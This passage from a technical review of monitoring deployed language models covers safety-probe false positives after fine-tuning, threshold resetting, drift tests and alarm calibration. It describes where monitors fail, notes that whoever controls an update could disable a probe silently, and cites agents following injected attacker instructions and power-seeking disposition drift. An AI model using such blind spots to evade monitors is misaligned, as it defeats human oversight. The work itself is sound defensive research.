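Shire and Kim also ran the same Mistral-7B v0.1 weights on two types of Nvidia processor, the V100 and the A100, so a functional check should show no change. The activations matched exactly at only one of 17 layers and differed by up to 0.156 at the others. But the ratio of false-positive rates stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029 at every layer, and AUROC changed by at most 0.000018.

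A monitor that required identical activations would have raised false alarms at 16 layers. The researchers had planned to accept differences of up to 0.0001. When the comparison exceeded that limit, they reran their fine-tuning experiments with both sides of the comparison on the A100, and none of their registered conclusions changed.

Four of the 18 cells, including the one with the worst rise in false-positive rate, lack complete records of which processor produced the activations. To explain that rise, a change of processor would have to alter the rate thousands of times as much as it did in the control, but the control covers only one model.

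### Does the length of the shift predict the damage?

A frozen probe responds only to activation shifts along its weight vector. To see how much this matters, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. They measured how far the average activation of benign prompts moved at layer 12, after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation on the old model. They also measured the cosine between this shift and the probe's weight vector.

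In the table, the movement along the probe is the length multiplied by the cosine. The worst ratio is the highest false-positive rate at any layer divided by the 1 per cent target.

| Training data | Steps | Length of shift | Cosine | Movement along the probe | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 25 | 28.9 | −0.0013 | −0.04 | 1.60 |
| Alpaca | 100 | 17.5 | −0.0014 | −0.02 | 1.44 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 25 | 51.2 | 0.0408 | 2.09 | 21.33 |
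| PKU-SafeRLHF | 100 | 22.3 | 0.0352 | 0.78 | 10.49 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca for 25 steps moved the activations further than fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF for 100 steps, but the PKU-SafeRLHF update had a far higher worst ratio. A monitor would rank these two updates correctly by their movement along the probe, but not by the length of the shift.

The lengths come from layer 12 and the worst ratios from other layers, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. But the results at layer 12 support the same conclusion. The share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged at that layer rose by 3.9 percentage points after 25 steps on Alpaca and by 10.5 points after 100 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF.

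All four shifts were nearly perpendicular to the probe. In 4,096 dimensions, the absolute cosine between a random direction and the probe averages about 0.012 and rarely exceeds 0.035. The cosines for the safety fine-tunes were therefore near or just above the top of the range expected by chance. A long shift still does a lot of damage at a cosine of 0.04.

At the same number of steps, the safety fine-tunes moved the activations further as well as more directly along the probe. The researchers had predicted that the safety fine-tunes would have larger cosines at similar drift lengths, but the lengths were too different to test this. Each row is also a single training run, so the comparison between 25 steps on Alpaca and 100 on PKU-SafeRLHF shows that length alone can mislead, but not how often it does.

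For both datasets, the worst ratio was lower and the shift was shorter after 100 training steps than after 25, so the longer training did not do more damage. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, but they did not test the cause.

### Re-setting the threshold

If the scores have moved but the ranking is intact, the simplest repair is to set a new threshold. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that 1 per cent of them reach. The probe's weights stay the same, and the operator needs no new labels. In the nine phase 1 cells, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. With fresh benign prompts from the same source, the range was 0.96 to 1.02.

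Resetting the threshold also shows how the update actually affected detection. After Mistral-7B's instruction tuning, the probe caught 79.1 per cent of harmful prompts at the old threshold, up from 39.6 per cent. With the threshold reset to restore a 1 per cent false positive rate, it caught only 35.1 per cent, so the update had made the probe slightly worse. In most of the other phase 1 cells, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

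Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, describes a more general version for security detectors that a company retrains often. At each release, the operator uses benign scores to convert raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.5 means a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Other systems can then keep their thresholds when the raw scores change. Berlin, who works at Cisco, tested the conversion on a credit-card fraud detector. For target false-positive rates from 10 down to 0.1 per cent, the relative error was at most 2.3 per cent. The test used a single detector, so it did not cover retraining.

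Berlin also gives a rule for how many benign examples this takes:

*n* ≈ 4 / (*r*²*p*)

where *p* is the target false-positive rate and *r* is the relative error that the operator will accept, with about 95 per cent confidence. A target of 1 per cent needs 1,600 examples for an error of 50 per cent either way, and 6,400 for 25 per cent. With 1,000 prompts the formula gives an error of 63 per cent, so a single re-set could easily leave the true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. Shire and Kim averaged over many divisions of their prompts, which removed this scatter from their results. An operator who sets the threshold once has to live with it.

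The stored prompts also have to come from the population on which the operator set the original threshold. Live traffic is a risky substitute because it contains an unknown share of harmful prompts. Keeping the threshold at the same rank within the traffic's scores worked when 1 per cent of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5 per cent, the false-positive rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.31 times the target on the main dataset, and the probe caught only 20.5 to 22.9 per cent of harmful prompts.

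Another alternative recomputes the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate that the probe reads. With an equal mix of harmful and benign prompts, this left the false-positive rate at 1.01 to 1.71 times the target. With live traffic, the rate was 4.7 to 24.4 times the target, and in eight of nine cells recomputing was worse than doing nothing.

Realignment, which maps the new activations back to the old model's coordinates, was also unreliable at the old threshold. The researchers tried it on all 18 cells and on their nine LoRA fine-tunes, fitting the map to the stored benign prompts. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a rotation, it was off by that much in 13. Ridge regression shrinks its predictions towards the average, which could distort the upper tail of the scores, but tests of this explanation gave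 mixed results. An operator who realigns a model therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate and may need a new threshold.

A new threshold can't restore information that the probe has lost. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* shows this with artificial scores. A pure shift in the scores left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550. Re-setting the threshold recovered 91 per cent of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17 to 37 per cent of the loss when the signal had weakened relative to the noise. The paper recommends regressing each prompt's new score on its old one to distinguish a shift from a weaker signal.

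*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* uses the same repair on models after harmful fine-tuning. It keeps the probe's weights and adjusts the threshold using only benign prompts, aiming for 5 per cent false positives. On Llama-3.1-8B, the frozen probes had AUROCs of 0.824 to 0.942 on held-out prompts, while a classifier using only the prompt's words reached 0.813. At the lower end of that range, the probe is hardly better than the word-based classifier, and moving the threshold doesn't change that.

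These checks and repairs suit only ordinary updates, because someone who controls an update or the stored prompts may be able to disable a probe without setting off an alarm.

### Do the results conflict with Duan's?

These results are compatible with Duan's finding that fine-tuning often makes probes stale, because the two studies measured different failures. Duan did not report how many benign prompts the probes flagged at their old thresholds.

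Duan reported the share of positive prompts that the probes detected at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for every updated model. Across all the updates, the median fall in this share was 10.0 percentage points for the harmfulness probe, 11.7 for high stakes, 6.7 for private data and 3.3 for refusal. Some of the damage would therefore have remained after an operator reset the threshold. The high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, so a small change in AUROC can hide a large loss of detection at the low false-positive rates that operators need.

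The studies differ on how far AUROC falls after fine-tuning, and two design choices may explain part of the difference. Duan pooled results from six fixed layers, while Shire and Kim took their main results from the layer that worked best on the old model. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106.

Duan's probes also read only the last token of each prompt, while theirs averaged over tokens. In the phase 2 repeat with last-token probes, the first fine-tuning of OLMo-2 lowered AUROC by 0.048, just short of Duan's limit for a large drop. The same update had raised it by 0.003 with the averaging probes.

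The checks are most useful together. The estimated-rate check and the direct count use only benign prompts, so they would miss an update that lowered the scores of harmful prompts and left the benign scores unchanged. An AUROC test would catch a large change of that kind, but it needs labelled prompts. An operator who kept the prompts from the probe's original evaluation can run both kinds of check with one pass through the new model. If AUROC has not fallen but the false-positive rate has changed, a new threshold should be enough. If AUROC has fallen, the probe needs realignment or retraining before the operator sets a new threshold.

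The largest gap in this evidence is the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold after quantisation. Duan's results show quantisation to be nearly harmless when measured by AUROC and by detection at a newly chosen threshold. None of the 16 public updates was a quantised copy of the old model. Some quantisation methods add a small constant offset to each coordinate, which could shift every score without changing the ranking. Until someone measures the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold, operators should count flags on their stored prompts after quantisation too.

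## What if the inputs changed and the model did not?

The checks described so far run the same prompts through two versions of a model. An operator who watches live traffic is comparing different prompts, and their activations can drift even if the weights have not changed. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) mentions input changes such as new topics in customer chats, new kinds of spam, and prompts unlike those developers used in testing.

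Part of this movement comes from a change in the mix of prompts. If Spanish prompts rise from 5 to 15 per cent of the traffic and the rest is English, the average activation moves by a tenth of the distance between the English and Spanish averages, even though the model processes each prompt exactly as before. A change of format, such as a new sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), can alter the activations for every request.

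The operator can check whether the model has changed too by running reference prompts, whose text never changes. If it has, the operator can separate the two effects by running a sample of the new traffic through the old model. Suppose the traffic's average position along some direction was 1.0 last month and is 1.6 now, and the old model gives 1.4 on the new traffic. Of the 0.6 increase, the inputs account for 0.4 and the model update for 0.2.

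This works only if the operator stores the reference prompts, including the system prompt, as exact token sequences. Otherwise an edit to the system prompt would look like a change in the model. Fixed prompts also help when nobody has announced an update. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's accuracy and style had changed while its version name stayed the same.

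### Comparing two windows of traffic

To test for traffic drift, an operator compares a recent window of activations with a reference window from a period when the system worked well. There are three common ways to make this comparison.

A per-feature test compares one coordinate at a time, often with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Shire and Kim applied to probe scores. With 4,096 coordinates and a 5 per cent significance level, about 205 would fail by chance. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a software library for checking data, therefore describes corrections for multiple tests. The strictest, Bonferroni, divides the 5 per cent by the number of coordinates. Per-feature tests also miss changes in how coordinates relate to each other. If two coordinates that were always equal, both +1 or both −1, start to take opposite signs, the distribution of each can stay the same.

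Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the coordinates together:

MMD² = (average *k* within the recent window) + (average *k* within the reference window) − 2 × (average *k* between the windows)

where *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²) measures how close two activations are. It is 1 if they are identical and nearly 0 if they are far apart, and the width σ sets what counts as far. If both windows come from the same distribution, the three averages nearly cancel. If the recent activations have moved elsewhere, the average between the windows falls and MMD² rises.

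A classifier test trains a small model to distinguish recent activations from reference activations, then computes its AUROC on held-out examples. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart. However, the AUROC could reach 1 just because every new prompt contains this year's date.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati et al., 2026) computes MMD on the deployed model's own activations. This is convenient, but updating the model also changes how drift is measured, so the operator has to run the reference window through the new model before comparing it with new traffic.

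### What a small p-value means

DataEval computes a p-value for MMD with a permutation test. It pools the two windows, repeatedly splits the pool at random, and counts how often a random split gives an MMD at least as large as the one between the original windows. A p-value of 0.01 means that 1 per cent of the random splits gave an MMD that large. This is evidence that the windows differ. It is not the probability that nothing has changed, and it does not measure the size of the shift or its effect on the model's answers.

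The test also assumes that the prompts can be shuffled freely. Fifty turns from one conversation resemble each other, so shuffling them as if they were independent can make a busy user's ordinary activity look like drift. Shuffling whole conversations avoids this.

With enough data, even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. If a probe's average score on harmless traffic rose by 0.02 standard deviations, and the scores were bell-shaped, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would rise to only 1.05 per cent. A simple comparison of averages would typically give a p-value of about 0.65 with 1,000 prompts from each period, but about 0.00001 with 100,000.

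One of DataEval's tests limits this problem by counting at most 75 cases when it computes significance, however large the batch. The average then has to move by about 0.2 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. As a result, the test can miss a large change in a small part of the traffic. If 1 per cent of prompts moved by ten standard deviations, the average would move by only 0.1 standard deviations.

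### Does the shape of the data help?

Two windows can have the same average and spread but different shapes, such as a ring and a filled disc. Persistent homology describes such shapes. As *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) explains, the method connects any two points within a distance ε of each other and records what happens as ε grows. H0 records when separate groups merge, and H1 records when loops appear and fill in. For example, points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line start as three groups. The points at 0 and 1 merge when ε reaches 1, and the point at 5 joins them when ε reaches 4.

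*Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, ICML 2026) tested whether topological features detect drift that simpler methods miss. It compared eight of these features with six standard methods on two datasets, using two embedding models and five random seeds. The three kinds of drift changed the mix of subtopics, the writing style, or the geometry of the embeddings. Yang designed all three to keep the centre of the data fixed or nearly fixed, which puts standard methods at a disadvantage.

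A topological distance based on H0 detected the change in geometry with an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD, the best standard method. Standard methods did better when the mix of subtopics changed, which is probably more common in live traffic. No method detected changes in style well. The topological methods took 37 to 45 milliseconds per window, so running time need not rule them out.

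A comparison with MMD depends heavily on the width σ. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, changed the shape of windows of 200 text embeddings without changing their mean or covariance. With σ set to the median distance between points, a common default, MMD had an AUROC of only 0.60. With σ at a quarter of that or less, it reached 1.00. Kaleche then set each method's threshold on 2,000 unchanged windows and tested it on 200 changed ones:

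| Method | Changed windows detected at 1% false positives | Time per window |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 100% | 0.04 ms |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on distance from the centre | 100% | 0.15 ms |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 64% | 0.46 ms |
| MMD with a well-chosen width | 100% | 1.01 ms |
| Persistent homology, total persistence | 75% | 4.64 ms |
| Persistent homology, first landscape | 0% | 4.64 ms |

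The two persistent homology rows use the same description of the shape and differ only in how they reduce it to a number. Kurtosis was as accurate as any method here and took less than a hundredth of the computation that persistent homology did. When Kaleche also held kurtosis constant, kurtosis and the persistence landscape both did poorly, but MMD with a well-chosen width still separated the windows perfectly. An operator would normally try MMD at several widths before turning to persistent homology. Neither Yang nor Kaleche tested whether the drift made a deployed model less accurate.

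### Tracking the error rate

DataEval describes a check that takes the model's predictions into account and needs little compute. It uses the entropy of the model's output probabilities to test whether the model has become less certain. A shift that leaves the model's confidence unchanged does not trigger an alarm, so the check also misses shifts that make the model confidently wrong.

With correct labels, an operator can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, raise an alarm when

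L > U + tolerance

where U is an upper confidence bound on the old error rate, L is a lower confidence bound on the new one, and the tolerance is the increase that the operator accepts. Suppose a model had a 10 per cent error rate on its old test data, the bound U is 12.5 per cent and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm then goes off once the data show, with the chosen confidence, that the new error rate is above 17.5 per cent.

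The labels may arrive late. The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after each new label. If the increase in error stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ. Repeating an ordinary test as data arrive does not give this guarantee.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 50 runs for each kind of image distortion. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although it looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In a second test, they added fog to photographs and checked how often a model's set of candidate labels included the right one. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently triggered an alarm.

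When the inputs keep changing, their method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it is slow to detect a late failure. In the example above, if the error rate stays at 10 per cent for 10,000 predictions and then jumps to 30 per cent, the running average takes another 6,000 predictions to reach 17.5 per cent. Starting a new test at every step gives a faster reaction but a weaker guarantee. The average time to a false alarm is then guaranteed only to be at least 1/δ steps, which is 20 steps when δ is 0.05.

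Lamaakal and colleagues avoid the long average by requesting labels for a random sample of recent cases. Their system operates normally only while an upper bound on the recent error rate stays below a limit, and otherwise it abstains or hands cases to a person. The bound is loose when there are few labels. With 100 labels and five errors, even a simple one-time bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 17 per cent. With so little data, their system might stop answering, while the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas would probably not raise an alarm.

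### Detecting harm without new labels

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, need no labels for the new data. Their test, Detectron, asks whether other models that fit the old data equally well could give different answers on the new data:

1. Train new classifiers to be correct on the labelled training data and to disagree with the deployed model on a small batch of new inputs. The training objective gives all the disagreements together less weight than one training example, so the classifiers disagree only where the old data allow it.
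2. Record the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagrees.
3. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of old data that the deployed model has not seen.
4. Raise an alarm if the new batch has more disagreement than 95 per cent of the old batches.

High disagreement means that the training data do not determine the right answers for the new inputs. A variant of the test uses the entropy of the combined predictions instead of disagreement.

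Detectron has to keep the labelled training data and train new classifiers for each check. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a method that needs no labels, training data or new classifiers after deployment. D3M gives the deployed model a last layer that produces a range of plausible scores instead of a single set. It draws many alternative predictions from that range and records the largest rate of disagreement with the model's usual answers. The alarm threshold is a high quantile of the same rate on held-out old data.

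The table shows how often each method detected a shift when given 10 or 50 new cases. CIFAR-10.1 is a new collection of photographs that imitates an old benchmark. The Camelyon17 tissue slides and the heart disease patient data each come from several hospitals.

| Method | False-alarm level | CIFAR-10.1, 10 / 50 | Camelyon17, 10 / 50 | Heart disease, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned kernel | 5% | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% | 9% / 27% |
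| Classifier test | 5% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 5% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% | 24% / 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 5% | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |
| D3M | 10% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% | 38% / 69% |

Detectron needs far fewer cases than the standard tests on most of these data. Nguyen and colleagues describe D3M as comparable to the best methods, but they allowed it a 10 per cent false-alarm level. The figures they give for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5 per cent. They also left out Detectron's entropy variant. They acknowledge that D3M's results varied a lot between runs. On the heart disease data with 50 cases, the standard deviation was 33 points.

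All three shifts in the table lower accuracy, so the results do not show whether the methods ignore harmless shifts. Detectron's 5 per cent figure applies when the data have not changed at all. Nguyen and colleagues did test a harmless shift. They trained a model on pre-2018 hospital records to predict deaths within 14 days, then tracked its performance in half-year steps. Performance hardly changed, and D3M seldom raised an alarm. When they trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell, and both D3M and the other methods detected the shift.

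Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a flaw in Detectron's training objective. It rewards a classifier for spreading its probability evenly over all the other answers, although one different answer is enough to disagree. They prove that with more than two classes, a classifier can optimise the objective perfectly without reaching the greatest possible disagreement. Their replacement rewards only lowering the probability of the deployed model's answer. On a five-class version of the heart disease data, it raised AUROC from 0.821 to 0.908 with 10 cases and from 0.913 to 0.984 with 20. According to their proof, the old objective can fail on a wider range of inputs as the number of classes grows, which would matter for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

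None of these studies of harmful shifts monitored a model that writes free text. Detectron's calibration alone can require 500 short training runs, which would take a lot of compute with a large language model. Training linear probes to agree on old activations and disagree on new ones would take much less compute and would test the safeguard itself, but these studies did not try it.

### Drift within a conversation

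A long conversation changes the input at every turn, because each new input includes the model's earlier replies. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether an operator could detect the resulting loss of accuracy from the replies alone. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 conversations of 100 turns. The model had to track, for example, the stock in several warehouses, and each turn reported new events and asked a question with an exact answer.

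The models answered about 60 per cent of the questions correctly in the first five turns but only about 10 per cent from turn 21 onwards, even when the questions did not become harder. When Şenol replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, they answered 65 to 71 per cent correctly over turns 21 to 100. The summary was shorter, contained no earlier replies and corrected every past mistake, so the experiment cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

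The candidate warning signals barely reacted. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini with the full history:

| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence (few contradictions between steps) | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability (similar wording in repeated replies) | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Şenol suggests that a model that has adopted a wrong state can reason from it coherently and repeatably. Agreement fell mostly after accuracy had already been lost.

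Şenol ran three evaluations, and no signal passed any of them. One tested whether a detector could catch the initial collapse. The collapse began at the first turn, so the detector had no normal period to learn from.

Another evaluation used the correct summaries, which prevented the collapse, and changed the difficulty of the questions partway through. A detector that tracked accuracy caught 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma within 33 turns. A detector that tracked coherence caught 11 for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 conversations without a change.

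The remaining evaluation tested whether any signal raised an alarm before accuracy did. A later analysis used a more responsive detector. Among the conversations where both coherence and accuracy raised an alarm, coherence did so first in 3 of 5 for GPT-4o-mini, but in 0 of 2 for Llama and 1 of 7 for Gemma.

A single conversation also contains too little data. For a test that averages right and wrong answers over the last *W* turns of *m* conversations, Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that it can reliably detect:

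smallest drop = (*z*₁σ₀ + *z*₂σ₁) / √(*mW*)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong outcome before and after the drop. *z*₁ is 1.64 for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detection. If accuracy starts at 0.8 and is averaged over 20 turns, the smallest detectable drop is 0.24 with one conversation, 0.10 with six and 0.05 with 18. These figures assume a single check. In simulations with the actual detectors, one conversation was enough to detect only drops of about 0.5, but the changes in difficulty had lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3.

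This limit applies to counting right and wrong answers. Activations might carry a clearer signal at each turn, but Şenol did not test them. The models tested are also well behind the best of late 2026, and even the hardest questions were too easy for the experiment to work with a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B.

Şenol recommends pooling many conversations, or asking the model the same question again without its earlier replies. Asking again keeps the user's information constant, much as reference prompts keep the input constant, so any consistent difference between the answers comes from the model's earlier replies. On 48 short maths problems, GPT-4o-mini solved 90 per cent when it saw only the user's messages and 69 per cent when it also saw its own replies. No one has yet tested whether a difference between the two answers would warn an operator in time.

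## How should alarms be calibrated and confirmed?

A drift score of 0.05 means little until the operator knows what scores harmless changes produce. Statisticians call the distribution of those scores the null distribution. To set a threshold from it, an operator takes three steps:

1. Collect drift scores from changes that left the behaviour of interest intact.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and use the matching percentile as the threshold. For a rate of 5 per cent, this is the 95th percentile.
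3. Keep the threshold fixed, run the monitor on harmless updates that played no part in setting it, and count the alarms.

### Which changes belong in the null distribution?

Repeated runs of the same model are the easiest to collect. Their results differ slightly because processors round after each addition, and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server handles at once. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the probability of a model's top token varied with the type and number of processors and the batch size. These differences can build up in written answers, since one changed token affects everything after it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes an earlier study in which accuracy on competition maths problems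 varied by up to 9 per cent across 12 set-ups, even though the model always picked its most likely token.

A threshold based only on repeated runs would be far too low, because an update that works as intended also changes the activations, usually by much more than a new processor does. The null distribution should therefore come mainly from past updates that the developer tested and accepted, and these should be the same kind as future updates.

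A harmless update can move an internal reading a long way. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and measured its activations along a direction for power-seeking. Training on correct advice moved the reading, and training on harmful advice instead moved it only about 50 per cent further, yet the correct advice did not make the model's answers more self-interested. On some traits, two harmful fine-tunes with different random seeds also differed by up to about 20 per cent of the harmful advice's effect. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3 per cent, so error bars based on prompts alone would be much too narrow.

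A score that compares two estimated directions needs its own null distribution. Varshney, in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, gives the cosine to expect between two estimates of the same direction when each uses half of the prompts:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = *n*ρ²/*d*

Here *n* is the number of prompts in each class, *d* is the length of the activation vector, and ρ is the distance between the class averages divided by the typical spread of one coordinate within a class. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts, the result ranged from 0.978 to 0.994 across layers.

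Varshney then used this kind of comparison to test quantisation. With 89 prompts per class, refusal directions computed from two halves of the prompts had an average cosine of 0.980 within the 4-bit model. The cosine between the original and 4-bit refusal directions was 0.965, more than two standard deviations lower, so the direction had rotated. At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999. Varshney reports this as "no detected movement" rather than as preservation of the direction, because the test could not have detected a small rotation. Neither result shows whether the quantised model refused less often.

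### How many past updates are enough?

Gao, in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies a standard rule for the smallest usable number of harmless cases. Suppose the operator sets the threshold at the highest of *m* harmless scores. The true false-alarm rate can exceed α only if all *m* scores happened to miss the top α of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − α)^*m*. To keep that probability below 5 per cent, the operator needs

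*m* ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

This gives 29 harmless cases for a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, 59 for 5 per cent and 299 for 1 per cent.

Few developers have 59 accepted updates of the same kind. With 20, there is a 36 per cent chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 5 per cent, even if the threshold is set at the highest score. If 20 held-out harmless updates then produce no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

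The cases must also be independent. Nghiem and colleagues tested their trait monitor on 468 checkpoints, but these came from only 36 training runs, and successive checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. An operator who treated them as 468 independent updates would be far too confident in the threshold.

### When a high AUROC does not give a useful alarm

Gao fixed each monitor's threshold before testing on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools and some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. The monitors read a Qwen2.5-7B agent's activations just after it received those instructions and predicted whether it would follow them. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as detected if any unsafe attempt triggered an alarm, and as a false alarm if any safe attempt did.

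One monitor, which averaged activations over all the tokens, had an AUROC of 0.922 across attempts. At the threshold for 5 per cent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. This can happen when a few harmless cases have the highest scores. For example, if six of 100 harmless cases score above every harmful case and the other 94 score below them all, the AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that allows at most five false alarms misses every harmful case.

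Two other monitors, by contrast, raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were meant to produce false alarms in 10 per cent of cases, but they produced them in 14 and 15 of 75 cases, or 18.7 and 20.0 per cent. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2 per cent. A threshold based on enough data can therefore still fail if new cases differ from the calibration cases. The test also had slightly fewer harmful cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had required.

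In another experiment, on agents that operate a website, the activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao set no threshold because there were only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. Adding activations to a text-based monitor did improve detection in two other tasks. At the 5 per cent setting, detection rose from 38 to 64 per cent for high-stakes prompts and from 61 to 72 per cent for predicting refusals.

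*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) reports a similar gap in a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle reduced successful episodes from 57 to 17 out of 100. In the failed episodes, a probe separated the steps just before the failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. Mahato and Ren set the probe's threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from episodes with a normal image. It still started 3.32 warnings per normal episode, although warnings were active for only 2.63 per cent of the steps.

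Some of those warnings may have been correct, because 43 of the 100 normal episodes in the main run also failed. The study can't give a reliable false-alarm rate, since Mahato and Ren tested the threshold on the same episodes they used to set it. The probe's training and test episodes also shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed. A proper test would need new starting positions and seeds, and separate normal episodes for setting the threshold. It would count false alarms and misses, and measure how much time each warning leaves.

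### Repeated checks

A robot episode contains many steps, and each step is another chance of a false alarm. If one check has a false-alarm probability *p* and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Gao gives these values for a rate of 5 per cent:

| Checks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

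A drift monitor that tests one harmless update with five metrics at four layers performs 20 checks. If each check had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 64 per cent. The scores are related, so the real chance is probably lower, but it could still be well above 5 per cent.

Operators can control the overall false alarm rate by calibrating all the checks together instead of separately. For each accepted update, the operator puts the metrics on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its typical score on harmless updates, and adds only the highest value to the null distribution. With a threshold at the 95th percentile of this distribution, about 5 per cent of harmless updates trigger an alarm from at least one check. Running the same prompts through an unchanged model every day adds little to the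 risk of a false alarm, because the scores hardly vary.

### How many alarms are real?

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 updates, of which 20 are harmful, and the monitor detects 90 per cent of the harmful ones. It raises 18 correct alarms. The number of false alarms depends on its rate for the other 980:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | All alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 67 | 27% |
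| 7.3% | 72 | 90 | 20% |
| 44% | 431 | 449 | 4% |

Raju reported the last two rates for Shesha and Procrustes at a shared threshold. Even at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, nearly three in four alarms are false, because harmless updates far outnumber harmful ones. If 200 of the 1,000 updates were harmful, 82 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

A second, independent test increases the share of alarms that are real. If a behavioural test confirms 90 per cent of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the false ones, then in the row with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, about 16 real and two or three false alarms remain, so 87 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real. The operator runs the behavioural test on 67 updates instead of 1,000. With a false-alarm rate of 44 per cent, the operator would run it on 449.

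However, four of the 20 harmful updates still go undetected, and two of those never reach the behavioural test because they raise no alarm. Testing a random 5 per cent of the 933 updates without an alarm would rarely find either, since the sample would contain only 0.1 harmful updates on average. It's safer to give every major release a full behavioural test, whatever its drift score.

### Measuring drift in behaviour

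A behavioural test also needs calibration, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Kaplan's test includes 30 questions about self-interest, which check whether the model would decline resources or access its task does not need, and 30 about whether it accepts human oversight. Each question comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests. Every version of the model responds to every prompt twice, and another language model labels the responses as aligned or not. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned responses.

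Comparing the two sets of answers from one version is a null test, because the true difference between them is zero. Across 40 versions, the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero twice for self-interest, once for oversight and never for harmful requests. By chance alone, about two of the 40 intervals for each category would exclude zero.

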